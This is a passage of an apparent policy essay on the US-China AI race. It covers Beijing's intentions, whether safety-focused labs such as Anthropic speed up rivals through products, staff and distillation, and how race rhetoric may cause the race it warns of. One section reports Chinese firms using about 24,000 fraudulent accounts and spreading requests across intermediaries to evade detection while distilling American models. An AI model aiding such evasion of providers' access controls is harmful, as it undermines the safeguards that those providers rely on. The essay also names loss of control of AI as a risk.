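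These texts suggest that people close to power in Beijing now take very advanced AI more seriously than the Skeptic supposed, but that they see it as a danger at least as much as a prize. Both views depend on believing that an intelligence explosion is possible, because someone who thinks it is science fiction has no reason to race towards it or fear it.

Beijing was also inconsistent about the danger of AI. After American executives spent a week in September warning that AI might destroy humanity, China dismissed the warnings as "fearmongering", according to The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026). Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026) says Beijing saw the calls to slow AI as an attempt to hold China back. But the same month, the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, publicly warned that enemies could use AI for "cognitive warfare against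 China" and endanger its political system.

The evidence on resources has changed less. In early 2025, ChinaTalk found that AI was one priority among many for Chinese leaders. Sheehan has since told Thompson that it is now "far and away" the technology they care most about, but that Xi sees it as something that helps many industries, whereas Americans judge every development by whether it brings AGI closer. There is still no sign of a central project that has gathered a large share of the country's chips to build superintelligence.

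Beijing has also let companies give away some of their best models, which would be odd if it thought those models would soon determine who dominates the world. Laboratory leaders told the Asia Society that officials had not pressured them to stop. However, Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting advanced Chinese models. Adopting those limits would be a better sign that it regards frontier AI as a strategic asset than another mention of AGI in a plan.

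### Why intent is hard to read

One difficulty is that the same work can serve very different goals. A company with no interest in AGI would still automate its programming to save money. MiniMax, a Chinese company that its peers consider purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 per cent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai built a system that found over 100 new designs for neural networks in two days. Qian thinks that most technical readers would describe both as attempts at recursive self-improvement, but neither organization used the phrase.

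Chinese researchers also tend to imagine a different route to AGI, and many expect AI to need a body. On this view, a robot would predict the result of an action, try it, and learn from what happened, and many rounds of this would gradually produce general intelligence. An American analyst who watches only for huge computing clusters and self-improving code could miss a serious Chinese effort of this kind. That effort would probably be slower than the one American companies have in mind, so it would offer less support for the claim that China would get there "nearly as soon". Liang, again an exception, thinks models of the physical world are irrelevant to reaching higher intelligence and that AI will solve robotics later.

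Public statements are also a poor guide to China's aims. Qian describes scientists who present AGI research as a contribution to the AI+ plan because that is what the state will fund. Company founders, by contrast, have reason to emphasize AGI when they want to impress investors, and Z.ai's chief executive gave one of his most ambitious accounts of it just before the company went public. Diplomats reveal even less. When Trump began saying "super intelligence" instead of AI in September, the Chinese foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026).

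A company's aims are also hard to separate from the state's. Charles Sun, a fellow at the Yale School of Management, describes in the DigiChina forum how subsidies and government contracts make it profitable for companies to do what Beijing wants before it orders them to. Some data centres that use Chinese chips reportedly pay up to 50% less for power. An outsider who sees Z.ai adapt its models to Huawei's chips can't tell whether the company is serving a national strategy or looking for customers. China's senior leaders may have no view on most of the technical choices. A guest on a podcast from the Center for Humane Technology calls them the "ultimate backstop" and says they can block an idea they oppose but usually leave the details to others.

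Then there is secrecy. The absence of a visible project is some evidence that there isn't one, but how much depends on how well Beijing could hide it. Suppose an analyst starts out thinking there is a 20 per cent chance of a central push for superintelligence. Suppose too that outsiders would see no clear sign of it half the time if it existed, and 95 per cent of the time if it didn't. Seeing no clear sign should then lower the analyst's estimate to

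(0.2 × 0.5) / (0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.12,

or about 12 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the result is reasonable. A project large enough to win would need many of China's scarce chips and best researchers, so it would be hard to hide completely. Nobody should treat the lack of evidence as proof, and nobody should treat possible secrecy as a reason to assume the worst.

### If Beijing changed its mind

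The insiders' best reply is that China's present aims matter little. A government can change its goals much faster than it can build chip factories or train researchers, and if superintelligence is as valuable as Amodei thinks, Beijing will want it once Chinese leaders understand what it is. Dean Ball, an American AI policy analyst whom Qian quotes, was thankful in December 2025 that China did not yet seem convinced about AGI. But he worried about what would happen if China became convinced late, because a country that starts late has to spend more to catch up.

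It would be reckless to plan a long American halt on the assumption that Beijing will never become interested in building superintelligence. Chinese companies already do much of the work that a national project would need, and Beijing can direct banks, companies and local governments in ways that Washington can't. VandeHei reports an estimate that China will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over the next five years. The November article in *Qiushi* suggests that the idea of an intelligence explosion has already reached the party's writers.

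But a change of mind in Beijing would take time to have any effect, so it would shorten the delay from an American stop without removing it. Take the earlier model in which American companies stop, China is three months behind, and dangerous capability is 12 months beyond today's frontier. If China could innovate only half as fast without new American models, the stop would delay that capability by 15 months. Now suppose that Beijing takes over the effort a year after China reaches today's frontier and restores the present pace at once. China would cover half the remaining distance in that year and the other half in the next six months, so the delay would still be nine months.

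The reply also assumes that Beijing will come to see the prize. The most obvious way is for an American company to demonstrate it, which is less likely if American companies have stopped. Chinese leaders also might not see the same prize. Sheehan told Thompson that he doubts superintelligence would give China a decisive strategic advantage, and that nuclear security specialists find the idea very hard to accept. If Xi's advisers agree with them, Beijing has less reason to gamble on being first.

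Beijing might also decide that superintelligence is too dangerous to build. The party cares intensely about control, and an AI that nobody can control would threaten it as much as anyone. The Cognitive Revolution's *Chinese AI*, a podcast episode with the head of a Beijing AI safety organization, points to national standards that already address loss of control. But Amodei and Altman fear superintelligence and are building towards it anyway, and Chinese leaders could reason the same way.

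The possibility that China will push for superintelligence later is a reason for the United States to watch what China does with its chips. If Beijing started gathering them into a few huge clusters, American companies that had paused could speed up again if they noticed in time, but they might not have time if AI were already improving itself quickly. The objection that China might push later is therefore much stronger against a pause that starts close to superintelligence than against one that starts while China would still need years to get there.

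## Whether safety-minded companies speed up their rivals

The Chinese government might come to want superintelligence because an American company had shown what the technology could do. AI companies already spur each other on in this way, including companies whose founders feared AI. A careful company can therefore unintentionally speed up the race by succeeding, and if it does, the premise that its participation does little harm is false.

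### One company founded in answer to another

OpenAI was founded to counter Google, which had bought the AI company DeepMind in 2014, and Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they distrusted Altman. Two of OpenAI's co-founders have since started competitors, Musk with xAI and Ilya Sutskever with Safe Superintelligence. The difference premise helps explain this pattern, because people who distrust the existing developers have a reason to start a new one.

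A new company does not necessarily speed up the field. Anthropic's founders were already building frontier models at OpenAI, so OpenAI lost much of what Anthropic gained. But Anthropic could raise its own money and buy its own chips, and it gave OpenAI another competitor. In Gan's model, a third company can considerably shorten the final stretch of AI development.

Anthropic's founders also thought they had to leave OpenAI quickly. According to the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI, *Empire of AI* (2025), they expected the cost of training a frontier model to keep rising until a new company could no longer catch up. If they had been right, staying might have permanently left the world with one fewer frontier company. But xAI and DeepSeek both started in 2023 and still reached the frontier or came close. The founders' departure probably did not determine how many competitors there would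 be by 2026, although it may well have affected how fast the early ones moved.

### What a successful product does

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 is the best evidence against the premise that safety-minded companies do little to speed up their rivals. OpenAI had begun selling access to GPT-3, ChatGPT's predecessor, in June 2020, so its rivals had known roughly what to do for more than two years. Hao reports that Jeff Dean, the head of Google Research, wanted to pool the company's computing power to train one giant model but could not persuade Google's leaders. Researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, but their leaders were not interested. Chinese companies treated large language models as one project among many.

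After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google declared a "code red" and merged its two AI laboratories. Mark Zuckerberg committed Meta's resources to generative AI, and Chinese investors began to fund very large models. A Chinese researcher told Hao that no team in China could have raised a billion dollars without a clear account of what the technology would be good for, which ChatGPT provided.

This is a before-and-after comparison, so it can't show how long rivals would otherwise have waited. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind all these models, and already had chatbots that it had not released widely. Another company might have released a popular chatbot in 2023 or 2024. Still, rivals that had known the method for two years changed their plans within months of seeing a popular product, which is evidence against the claim that they would have raced at the same speed anyway.

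Anthropic had a chatbot months before OpenAI released ChatGPT but held it back. Its restraint therefore delayed the AI boom by a few months at most, which supports the premise that the race would continue without it. But OpenAI built ChatGPT with technology that Anthropic's founders had helped to develop.

Anthropic's coding agents, which write and run software with little supervision, are a more recent case. In February 2026, the company accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with Claude. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* lists more than 13 million exchanges for MiniMax, aimed at agentic coding and software tool use, another 3.4 million for Moonshot, and only about 150,000 for DeepSeek. MiniMax and Moonshot targeted skills in which Claude was ahead, so Anthropic's lead seems to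 have influenced what its rivals worked on. It is less clear that the lead made them work faster, since coding agents were an obvious way to make money.

Anthropic gave only selected partners access to Mythos Preview, which made the model much harder to copy, but it also publicly described what the model could do. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes a possible "four minute mile" effect, in which one laboratory's breakthrough convinces others that they can do it too, so they put more effort into it. Anthropic quotes a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had a "fully automatic Gatling gun". Such alarm could lead to more spending, but an analyst's alarm is much weaker evidence than Google's reorganization after ChatGPT.

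### Staff and published methods

In January 2020, several of Anthropic's future founders published a paper on scaling laws while still at OpenAI. The paper gave anyone with enough money a reason to train a bigger model. The idea of scaling also spread when researchers changed companies. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety research at OpenAI, moved to DeepMind in October 2019 and, by Hao's account, soon circulated a memo there on the benefits of scaling up language models. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into them.

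Safety research can also speed up AI. Amodei and others wanted a way to teach AI goals that are hard to write down, and in 2017 they published a method now called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare a model's answers, and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. The method also made language models pleasant enough to sell, and ChatGPT depended on it.

Ideas now spread quickly even when companies try to keep them secret. OpenAI's o1 was the first "reasoning" model, which works through a problem at length before answering. Within months of its release, several laboratories had produced reasoning models of their own, sometimes with several times less training compute. Epoch AI nonetheless doubts that copying can make up for a tenfold disadvantage in compute. The follower still has to work out what the leader did and then train a model, which might take three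 months, and the leader can copy the follower's ideas too.

That is reassuring for someone who worries mainly about China catching up, but much less so for someone who worries about the pace of AI. If knowledge flows equally in both directions, the gap stays the same and everybody moves faster. Anthropic generally keeps its capabilities research to itself, so it probably passes less knowledge to rivals than OpenAI did in 2020, but it can't stop its employees from leaving with what they know.

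### Learning from a rival's model

Distillation requires only a stronger model's answers to train on, not a published method or a new recruit. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to train one of Alibaba's models. The case comes from a Reuters review of over 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents, published by AsiaOne as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation was attractive because one expensive query could be used repeatedly.

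On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American AI models on an industrial scale: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies called distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' AI strategy, according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. They said the companies had spread their requests across many accounts and intermediaries to avoid detection, and that Beijing tacitly encouraged the practice but did not direct it. Moonshot had allegedly distilled 18 American models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.

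China's commerce ministry replied the next day that the charge had no basis in fact or law. It called distillation a neutral technique and a "common practice", and said American companies had disclosed that they distilled Chinese models extensively (Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026)). The ministry had answered similarly in July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation with commentary, points out that the ministry rejected the accusation while also arguing that everybody distils. In private talks in Chengdu that month, however, Chinese officials told their American counterparts that they were open to acting against real theft of intellectual property, but made no concrete commitments.

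The ministry is right that learning goes both ways. Fortune (2026) reports that the American company Cursor built its coding model Composer 2 on Moonshot's Kimi. But Moonshot gives away Kimi's weights for others to build on, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic restrict using their models' answers to train competing models.

A US official told Reuters that the US government considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers disagreed, saying it was one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

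Some researchers who have studied the technical side agree with the second view. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, calls distillation "far from being the primary driver of progress for Chinese labs". Nathan Lambert, in *How distillation is used today*, explains why it may be getting less important. Copied answers help most at the start of the later stages of training, particularly when a developer is moving into a new subject. After that, the model must improve by trial and error, which takes a lot of compute and can't be copied from a rival's answers. As developers do more of this, copying contributes less to the final result. Lambert also thinks Fable 5 came out too late to have helped Kimi K3. The agencies could still be right that Moonshot collected Fable 5's answers, even if Kimi K3 didn't benefit from them.

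Distillation could have a large effect even if it is only one factor among several. Epoch AI guesses, from what it calls patchy evidence, that it can cut the compute a model needs several-fold. Scott Alexander estimates that ten times as much compute is worth one to two years. If so, a threefold saving would be worth about 6 to 11 months (log₁₀ 3 ≈ 0.48 of the time), while the whole measured American lead is about three to eight months. The 6-to-11-month figure is probably too high, because the saving is unlikely to apply to everything a model can do. Interconnected, a blog on technology and China, expects that losing distillation would be only a "temporary setback", and mostly for independent laboratories.

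Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, connects competition among companies to competition between countries. Anthropic wants to stay ahead partly to keep powerful AI out of the hands of the Chinese military. Yet Reuters reviewed over 80 papers and patents and found that Chinese military researchers have trained defence systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). Anthropic tries to prevent this. But the more a safety insider blames distillation for China's progress, the harder it is to maintain that American companies do little to speed China up.

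A single company can answer the charge of speeding up rivals better than the whole industry can. If Anthropic disappeared, Chinese developers could still learn from ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok, all of which they already use. Anthropic therefore adds only what they can learn from Claude but not from the other models, and only until those models catch up. In February, Lambert judged that no other model quite matched Claude as an agent, but expected the difference to shrink over the next few months.

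Anthropic could also stop selling direct access to its best models and offer them only inside its own products. That would make distillation harder, but Lambert doubts any leading laboratory will give up such a basic part of its business soon. Until one does, the companies are choosing to accept some of the acceleration in exchange for revenue.

### "Moderate accelerationists"

One critic within the AI safety community has argued from this history that Anthropic's founders were in effect "moderate accelerationists" who sped up AI while giving flawed reasons for thinking they were making it safer. The critic thinks nothing they did afterwards could make up for the damage they did by scaling up GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI and then founding a safety company that competed on capability.

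A good deal of evidence supports the first charge. Hao reports that Amodei wanted to train GPT-3 on all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer, when developers considered a few dozen chips a lot. Some colleagues preferred a more gradual approach. An enlarged GPT-2 had also helped win over Bill Gates, the one holdout at Microsoft against a billion-dollar investment in OpenAI.

The people who scaled up GPT gave several reasons at the time. One was that somebody else would soon do it, which now looks doubtful because Google and Meta did so little even after seeing GPT-3. Another was that getting ahead would give them time to make the models safe before release, but they turned out not to control releases. Altman and Microsoft quickly turned GPT-3 into a commercial product, and Amodei reportedly felt that Altman had misled him.

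Their best reason was what researchers call a hardware overhang. If developers hold back while chips get cheaper and more plentiful, somebody may later scale up very suddenly, leaving society less time to adjust. On this view, some of the faster progress in 2020 meant slower progress in later years, when haste would have been more dangerous. The critic replies that buying more chips also leads manufacturers to make more. That is true of the boom after ChatGPT, but chips would have improved somewhat without it, so the overhang is probably a valid excuse for part of the early acceleration.

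The charge against Anthropic is weaker. The critic concedes that the company has been less reckless than OpenAI with its releases, and that none of its early products were a major advance. In October 2024, Anthropic did release an early agent that could operate a computer, a step in a direction that worried many safety researchers. But the critic attributes most of the damage to GPT-2, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and closing Anthropic now would not undo it. This history gives more reason to distrust the founders' judgement about what is inevitable than to conclude that their company does harm today.

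### The race to the top

Amodei answers that a company can change how its rivals behave as well as how fast they move. For example, he says many candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and when one accepts an offer he asks them to "please tell the companies you turned down" what the practice was. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He says customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect, and that people underestimate this influence because it happens out of sight.

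In a July 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, gave two further ways a frontier company can help. It can develop safety measures so cheap that its competitors have little reason not to adopt them, and it can tell the public what the most powerful models are doing. One of his examples of practical safety work is a set of filters that make Claude much harder to jailbreak.

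The recruiting story is plausible because AI companies compete fiercely for a small number of people. But it is hard to check, because Amodei tells it without naming a practice or a company that adopted one. He has seen thousands of candidates, but he is judging his own strategy.

A public example is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which promised stronger safeguards as its models became more dangerous. OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon published similar policies. But the British government had asked the leading companies for such policies before its AI summit that autumn, so competition for staff may have played little part. Anthropic had also been promoting the idea to governments, and may have influenced its rivals that way. The critic who calls its founders accelerationists thinks the policies were weak and mainly helped companies put off regulation. The episode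 is decent evidence that a frontier company can get its rivals to publish similar policies, but weaker evidence that their models became safer.

The race to the top also depends on the same success that speeds up the field. Some of the people Anthropic attracts with its safety practices make its models more capable. Amodei acknowledges that the leading company "can pull others upward with more force" but also accelerates the field. He thinks Anthropic's record vindicates the strategy overall, and says the company has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But he also believes that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that is behind. If so, a company in second place would lose only some of its influence over its rivals' safety practices, and it would put less pressure on them to catch up.

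### How much acceleration

Karnofsky expects "a slight slowing down, but not a large slowing down" if everyone who thinks AI is very dangerous stayed away from AI companies, because plenty of people who want to win would take over the money and many of the staff. He thinks Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it alone dropped out. He would welcome slower progress in itself, but believes the world would be worse off without the safety-minded developers. He is married to Anthropic's president and says he is not neutral.

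Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who joined Anthropic in November 2025, is less confident. He counts the company's "marginal role in exacerbating race dynamics, accelerating timelines" as a real downside. He thinks the good it does probably outweighs this, but he is "less sure" than he would like to be. The accelerationism critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. All three are offering considered impressions, and none has tried to calculate the effect.

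A sound estimate would have to compare when AI becomes dangerous with when it would have become dangerous without the company. Releasing a chatbot two years earlier does not make superintelligence arrive two years earlier if shortages of chips or electricity later slow everyone down. The estimate would also have to account for the staff, investors and customers who would otherwise have gone to a rival. It should avoid counting the same months of acceleration twice, since a product that attracts investment also gives rivals a model to distil.

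The best evidence on whether a major release sped up rivals would be their budgets and research plans from before and after it. Hao's reporting provides something like this for ChatGPT, but without figures. For Anthropic's coding agents and Mythos Preview, the companies themselves are best placed to know whether rivals sped up.

The earlier break-even example shows roughly how precise the estimate needs to be. Suppose others are certain to build powerful AI. With the same invented numbers and no added haste, the risk of catastrophe is 17 per cent if the careful company stays in the race and 20 per cent if it leaves. If its presence makes everyone hurry, itself included, it can add up to 3 percentage points of risk before leaving becomes the safer choice. If each month of lost time adds half a point, it reaches that limit by speeding up the field by six months. Karnofsky's slight slowing might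 well be less than that, while a few years would be far more.

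## Whether talk of a national race helps to cause one

AI companies can also affect the race through what they tell governments about it. If the US government acts on a belief that China is racing to superintelligence, and the Chinese government responds by racing, the people who spread that belief have helped to cause the race they warned about. Companies that spread it would then have done harm by participating, even if their products had not sped anyone up.

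### Two ways a race could start

The sociologist Robert Merton described the "self-fulfilling prophecy" in 1948, using the example of a sound bank. A rumour spreads that the bank can't pay its depositors, they all rush to withdraw their money, and the bank fails because it doesn't keep enough cash to pay everyone at once. The belief was false when people began to act on it, and their actions made it true. Merton added that the believers then treat the result as proof that they were right from the start.

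In the AI version, US officials wrongly come to believe that China is racing to build superintelligence. They cut off its supply of chips and fund a crash programme of their own. China's leaders conclude that they can't let the United States alone have superintelligence and start a crash programme too, so anyone who checks now will find that China is racing.

The false belief needn't be strong. In the earlier assurance game, each country did better by holding back if it thought the chance of the other racing was below one third. Suppose both put the chance at 20 per cent, so neither races. If a mistaken report raises Washington's estimate to 40 per cent, Washington races, Beijing sees this and races too, and the report comes true. In the prisoner's dilemma, both would have raced whatever they believed, so the report would have made no difference.

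The political scientist John Herz named the security dilemma in 1950, and Robert Jervis developed the idea in 1978. A country that only wants to be safe builds weapons. Its neighbour can't be sure they are for defence, so it builds weapons too, and the first country ends up less safe than before. This can happen even if neither side has a false belief about what the other is doing. Jervis argued that the problem is worst when attack is easier than defence and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones. At least the second condition seems to hold for AI. A model that finds software flaws can help engineers fix them or help spies exploit them. Anthropic wants a lead so that it has time for alignment work, but an American president could use the same lead against China.

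If talk of a race is a self-fulfilling prophecy, one would expect China to have had little interest in racing to superintelligence before the United States acted, and more afterwards. In that case, better information about China could have prevented the race. If the problem is a security dilemma, one would expect China to respond more to what the US government does than to what Americans say, and to start by protecting whatever the US government can cut off. Better information would then help less, because each side would be right that the other could hurt it.

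### The German bomb and the missile gap

In 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The fear was reasonable, since chemists in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission months before. By late 1944, Allied investigators had learned that Germany was not close to building a bomb, but the American project continued and almost nobody resigned. A speaker in Carnegie Council's *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* concludes that "we created this destructive power essentially out of fear", and compares this with American and Chinese AI.

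Germany knew too little about the secret American atomic bomb project to respond to it, so the fear of a race with Germany did not cause one. But the project helped to start a race with the Soviet Union. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that this pointed to secret work on a bomb.

The missile gap is closer to what critics of the AI race fear. In the late 1950s, US Air Force officers and politicians, including John F. Kennedy, warned that the Soviet Union was pulling far ahead in long-range missiles. By September 1961, American intelligence knew that the Soviets had only a handful and that the United States was ahead. The United States still deployed 1,000 Minuteman missiles. In 1967, Robert McNamara, defence secretary since Kennedy took office, said that the country had built more than it needed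 because it was unsure of Soviet plans, and that the Soviet build-up was partly a reaction to the American one.

It is hard to say how large a part talk of a race plays in causing one. Harold Brown, a later defence secretary, complained that the Soviets built weapons whether America built or cut its own.

### Who says there is a race

In April 2026, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim published *When the Chips Are Down*, a study of how technology companies and their allies used the idea of an AI race with China. Lu described the research in a Transformer article, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which draws on advertisements, industry papers, testimony to Congress, lobbying, government contracts and interviews with China specialists. She traces the argument from 2017 and compares what each speaker said about China with what that speaker wanted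 from Washington.

The technology companies and investors that invoked competition with China wanted very different things. In 2018, Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate that restricting facial recognition would leave American companies behind Chinese ones. Scale AI, which warned Congress about Chinese military AI, won a $249 million defence contract in 2022. In 2024, a campaign funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz told Californians that a bill requiring safety tests would "let China take the lead on AI". Anthropic cited China as a reason to restrict chip sales, while Nvidia argued that America would win by selling its technology to the world.

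Safety insiders and their allies had a narrower but important role. According to Lu, three ideas became popular among officials after ChatGPT appeared: AGI was imminent, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever got there first would gain lasting dominance. These ideas gave the contest a finish line, which Zuckerberg's complaint about facial recognition did not. Insiders also had a commercial use for the finish line. Amadori and colleagues, who call the third idea the "dominance doctrine", quote a pitch to investors in which Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up".

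People worried about AI safety also helped bring about the chip controls. Lu cites WIRED reporting that traces the controls to a small group of officials and researchers, including Jason Matheny, who had studied existential risk at Oxford, and Tarun Chhabra, who became a White House adviser. In The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, Paul Triolo traces them partly to "compute governance", an idea from AI safety circles that governments can control AI by controlling chips. Speaking for Anthropic in the Senate, Chhabra (2025) later complained that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or quickly enough.

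Lu also describes grants from Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, to the think tanks CSET and RAND and to a fellowship that placed AI specialists in government. The foundation, since renamed, is *Transformer*'s main funder, so Lu had little to gain by exaggerating this part. But officials had their own reasons to restrict chips. Triolo writes that they justified the controls mainly by the risk that China's military would use the chips, for example in supercomputers that model weapons. The history shows that safety insiders had influence, but Washington might have restricted China's access to chips even without them.

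OpenAI is harder to separate from the rest of the industry. Lu cites a New Yorker report that Altman warned American spy agencies in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to compete. One official concluded that the warning "was just being used as a sales pitch". In its comments on Trump's AI Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times, including to argue for looser copyright rules on training data.

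Amodei seems to have changed his mind about the danger of such talk. Triolo quotes him warning in 2017 that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen". By 2024, he was proposing that a coalition of democracies scale up AI quickly, keep chips from its adversaries, and use AI for "robust military superiority". The coalition would share the benefits with countries that supported its strategy, until its adversaries preferred to "give up competing with democracies", and he hoped the result would be an "eternal 1991".

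A Chinese official could read that essay correctly and still find it threatening, because the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991. A pure security dilemma arises between countries that want only to be safe, and Amodei's coalition wanted more than that. He could answer that he was offering China prosperity and that a world led by autocracies would be much worse. But to the CCP, an offer that requires it to give up competing is a threat, and no reassurance about American intentions would remove it.

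Short deadlines make it seem reasonable to act before finding out what China intends. ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* challenges the assumption in Anthropic's *2028* that everything important will happen within two years, and points out that Amodei had earlier expected transformative AI in 2026 or 2027. A forecast can slip by a year and still be roughly right, but if the deadline keeps moving, there is never a good time to find out China's intentions.

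### Three dangers of a race

Rendall and colleagues argue that a race to superintelligence would be dangerous in three ways. The United States might lose it. The race might cause a war, since rivals can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so each might think itself stronger. A country that expected to fall behind might also hand nuclear decisions to machines or strike early. Finally, people might lose control of the AI, whichever country built it.

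They are fairly cautious about predicting war, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and neither government would lightly attack a nuclear-armed rival over its data centres. But they think the danger would grow if one country's AI were visibly improving itself. They also think a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war, because Taiwan makes so many advanced chips.

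Fear of China can increase the risk of losing control of AI, which is the danger that safety insiders fear most. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might accept "a double-digit risk of losing control" to avoid falling behind. The US Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed a similar preference about nuclear war. Persuading officials that a Chinese lead would be unbearable may also persuade them to accept a greater risk of losing control.

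In October 2026, Rendall and colleagues thought that China was not yet set on a race for superintelligence. They saw less secrecy and fewer controls on technology than during the nuclear arms race, and China was not obviously talking or acting, at least in public, as if it meant to reach superintelligence first. They also doubted that the United States was consistently racing, since it had allowed some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. They quoted Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion that people linked to the United States had "almost entirely constructed and promoted" the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence. But they warned that China might feel compelled to race if the story took hold.

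The available evidence on China's chips and spending supports their account of its behaviour, but their point about secrecy is getting weaker. Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners, Washington tightened its chip rules again in November, and Beijing was reportedly considering limits on exporting its best models. Each step has a defensive purpose, as early steps in a security dilemma usually do.

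### What China did after each American step

The October 2022 chip controls came a month before ChatGPT's release. Analysts at Fudan University contrast them with the first Trump administration's restrictions on individual companies. In their view, the Biden administration was trying to control "what determines the ceiling on capability". That is a fair description of the policy, so China could understand it correctly and still feel threatened.

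Some of China's response to the controls is easy to trace. Triolo lists bans on exports of critical minerals and rare earths as retaliation, although by 2025 the two countries were also fighting over tariffs. The effect on Chinese chipmaking is harder to measure. Steinfeld (2025) warns that controls make the Chinese government and Chinese firms more eager to develop their own technology, including in directions the United States can't control. Asia Society's *Rethinking the Small Yard High Fence* quotes a 2024 study by the think tank CSIS that found the controls risked "accelerating China's relative technological gains". Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect" from the controls and China's response, with each side resorting to harsher measures.

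This is roughly what the security dilemma predicts. China worked hardest on making the chips Washington had cut off, and it put pressure on America by restricting minerals America needed. But a government that wanted AI only for its factories might have done both, so these actions don't show that China is racing to superintelligence.

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission was publicly proposing what Altman had accused China of doing seven years earlier, although nothing connects its proposal to his pitch. No Chinese decision has a clear link to the proposal either. Xi told the Politburo five months later to seize the advantage in AI, but DeepSeek's success in January 2025 explains the timing better.

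The Trump administration began its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring a "race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan came out just before China's main AI conference, in Shanghai. Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who attended the conference, told Lu that a Chinese participant had said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is the most direct evidence that American words, and not just chip controls, can affect China's choices, though it is a secondhand remark from one unnamed person.

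Later Chinese plans give no clear sign that the Action Plan pushed Beijing into a race for AGI. Lu finds no mention of AGI or superintelligence in the AI+ plan, which China's cabinet published a month after the Action Plan, but officials had probably written most of it before the American plan appeared. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 mentions AGI, but too vaguely to show that it was a response.

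China responded immediately to Amodei's September 2026 essay. Foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026). An editorial in the state-run Global Times was harsher, calling the essay a "Cold War playbook". The editorial also argued that excluding China would increase the "risks of loss of control" worldwide, as The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026) reported.

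Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the Global Times that Amodei was contradicting himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to widen the American lead. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, thought such talk helps AI companies by turning them into "strategic infrastructure" and raising their value. A state newspaper chose these critics, and China has an interest in getting more chips. But Xiang's objection is reasonable, and Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society raised much the same one when she asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington was also restricting China's access to compute.

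Despite the dispute, the two governments were preparing to discuss the safety of frontier AI that month, and Trump and Xi planned to meet on 24 September. Beijing continued to object to American measures. In October its commerce ministry said it opposed US sanctions on Chinese AI companies, according to Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). Such protests are easy to make, so they are poor evidence of a decision to race.

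Race talk had its clearest effect that September in Washington. Trump dismissed the calls to slow down because the United States was leading China and "whoever wins AI wins". Amodei wanted both a slower pace and a longer lead over China, but Trump used the goal of leading China to reject a slower pace. Such talk also makes cooperation politically risky. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists at an event on AI regulation, conservatives attacked him for "schmoozing" with Chinese officials.

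### The reply that China's ambitions came first

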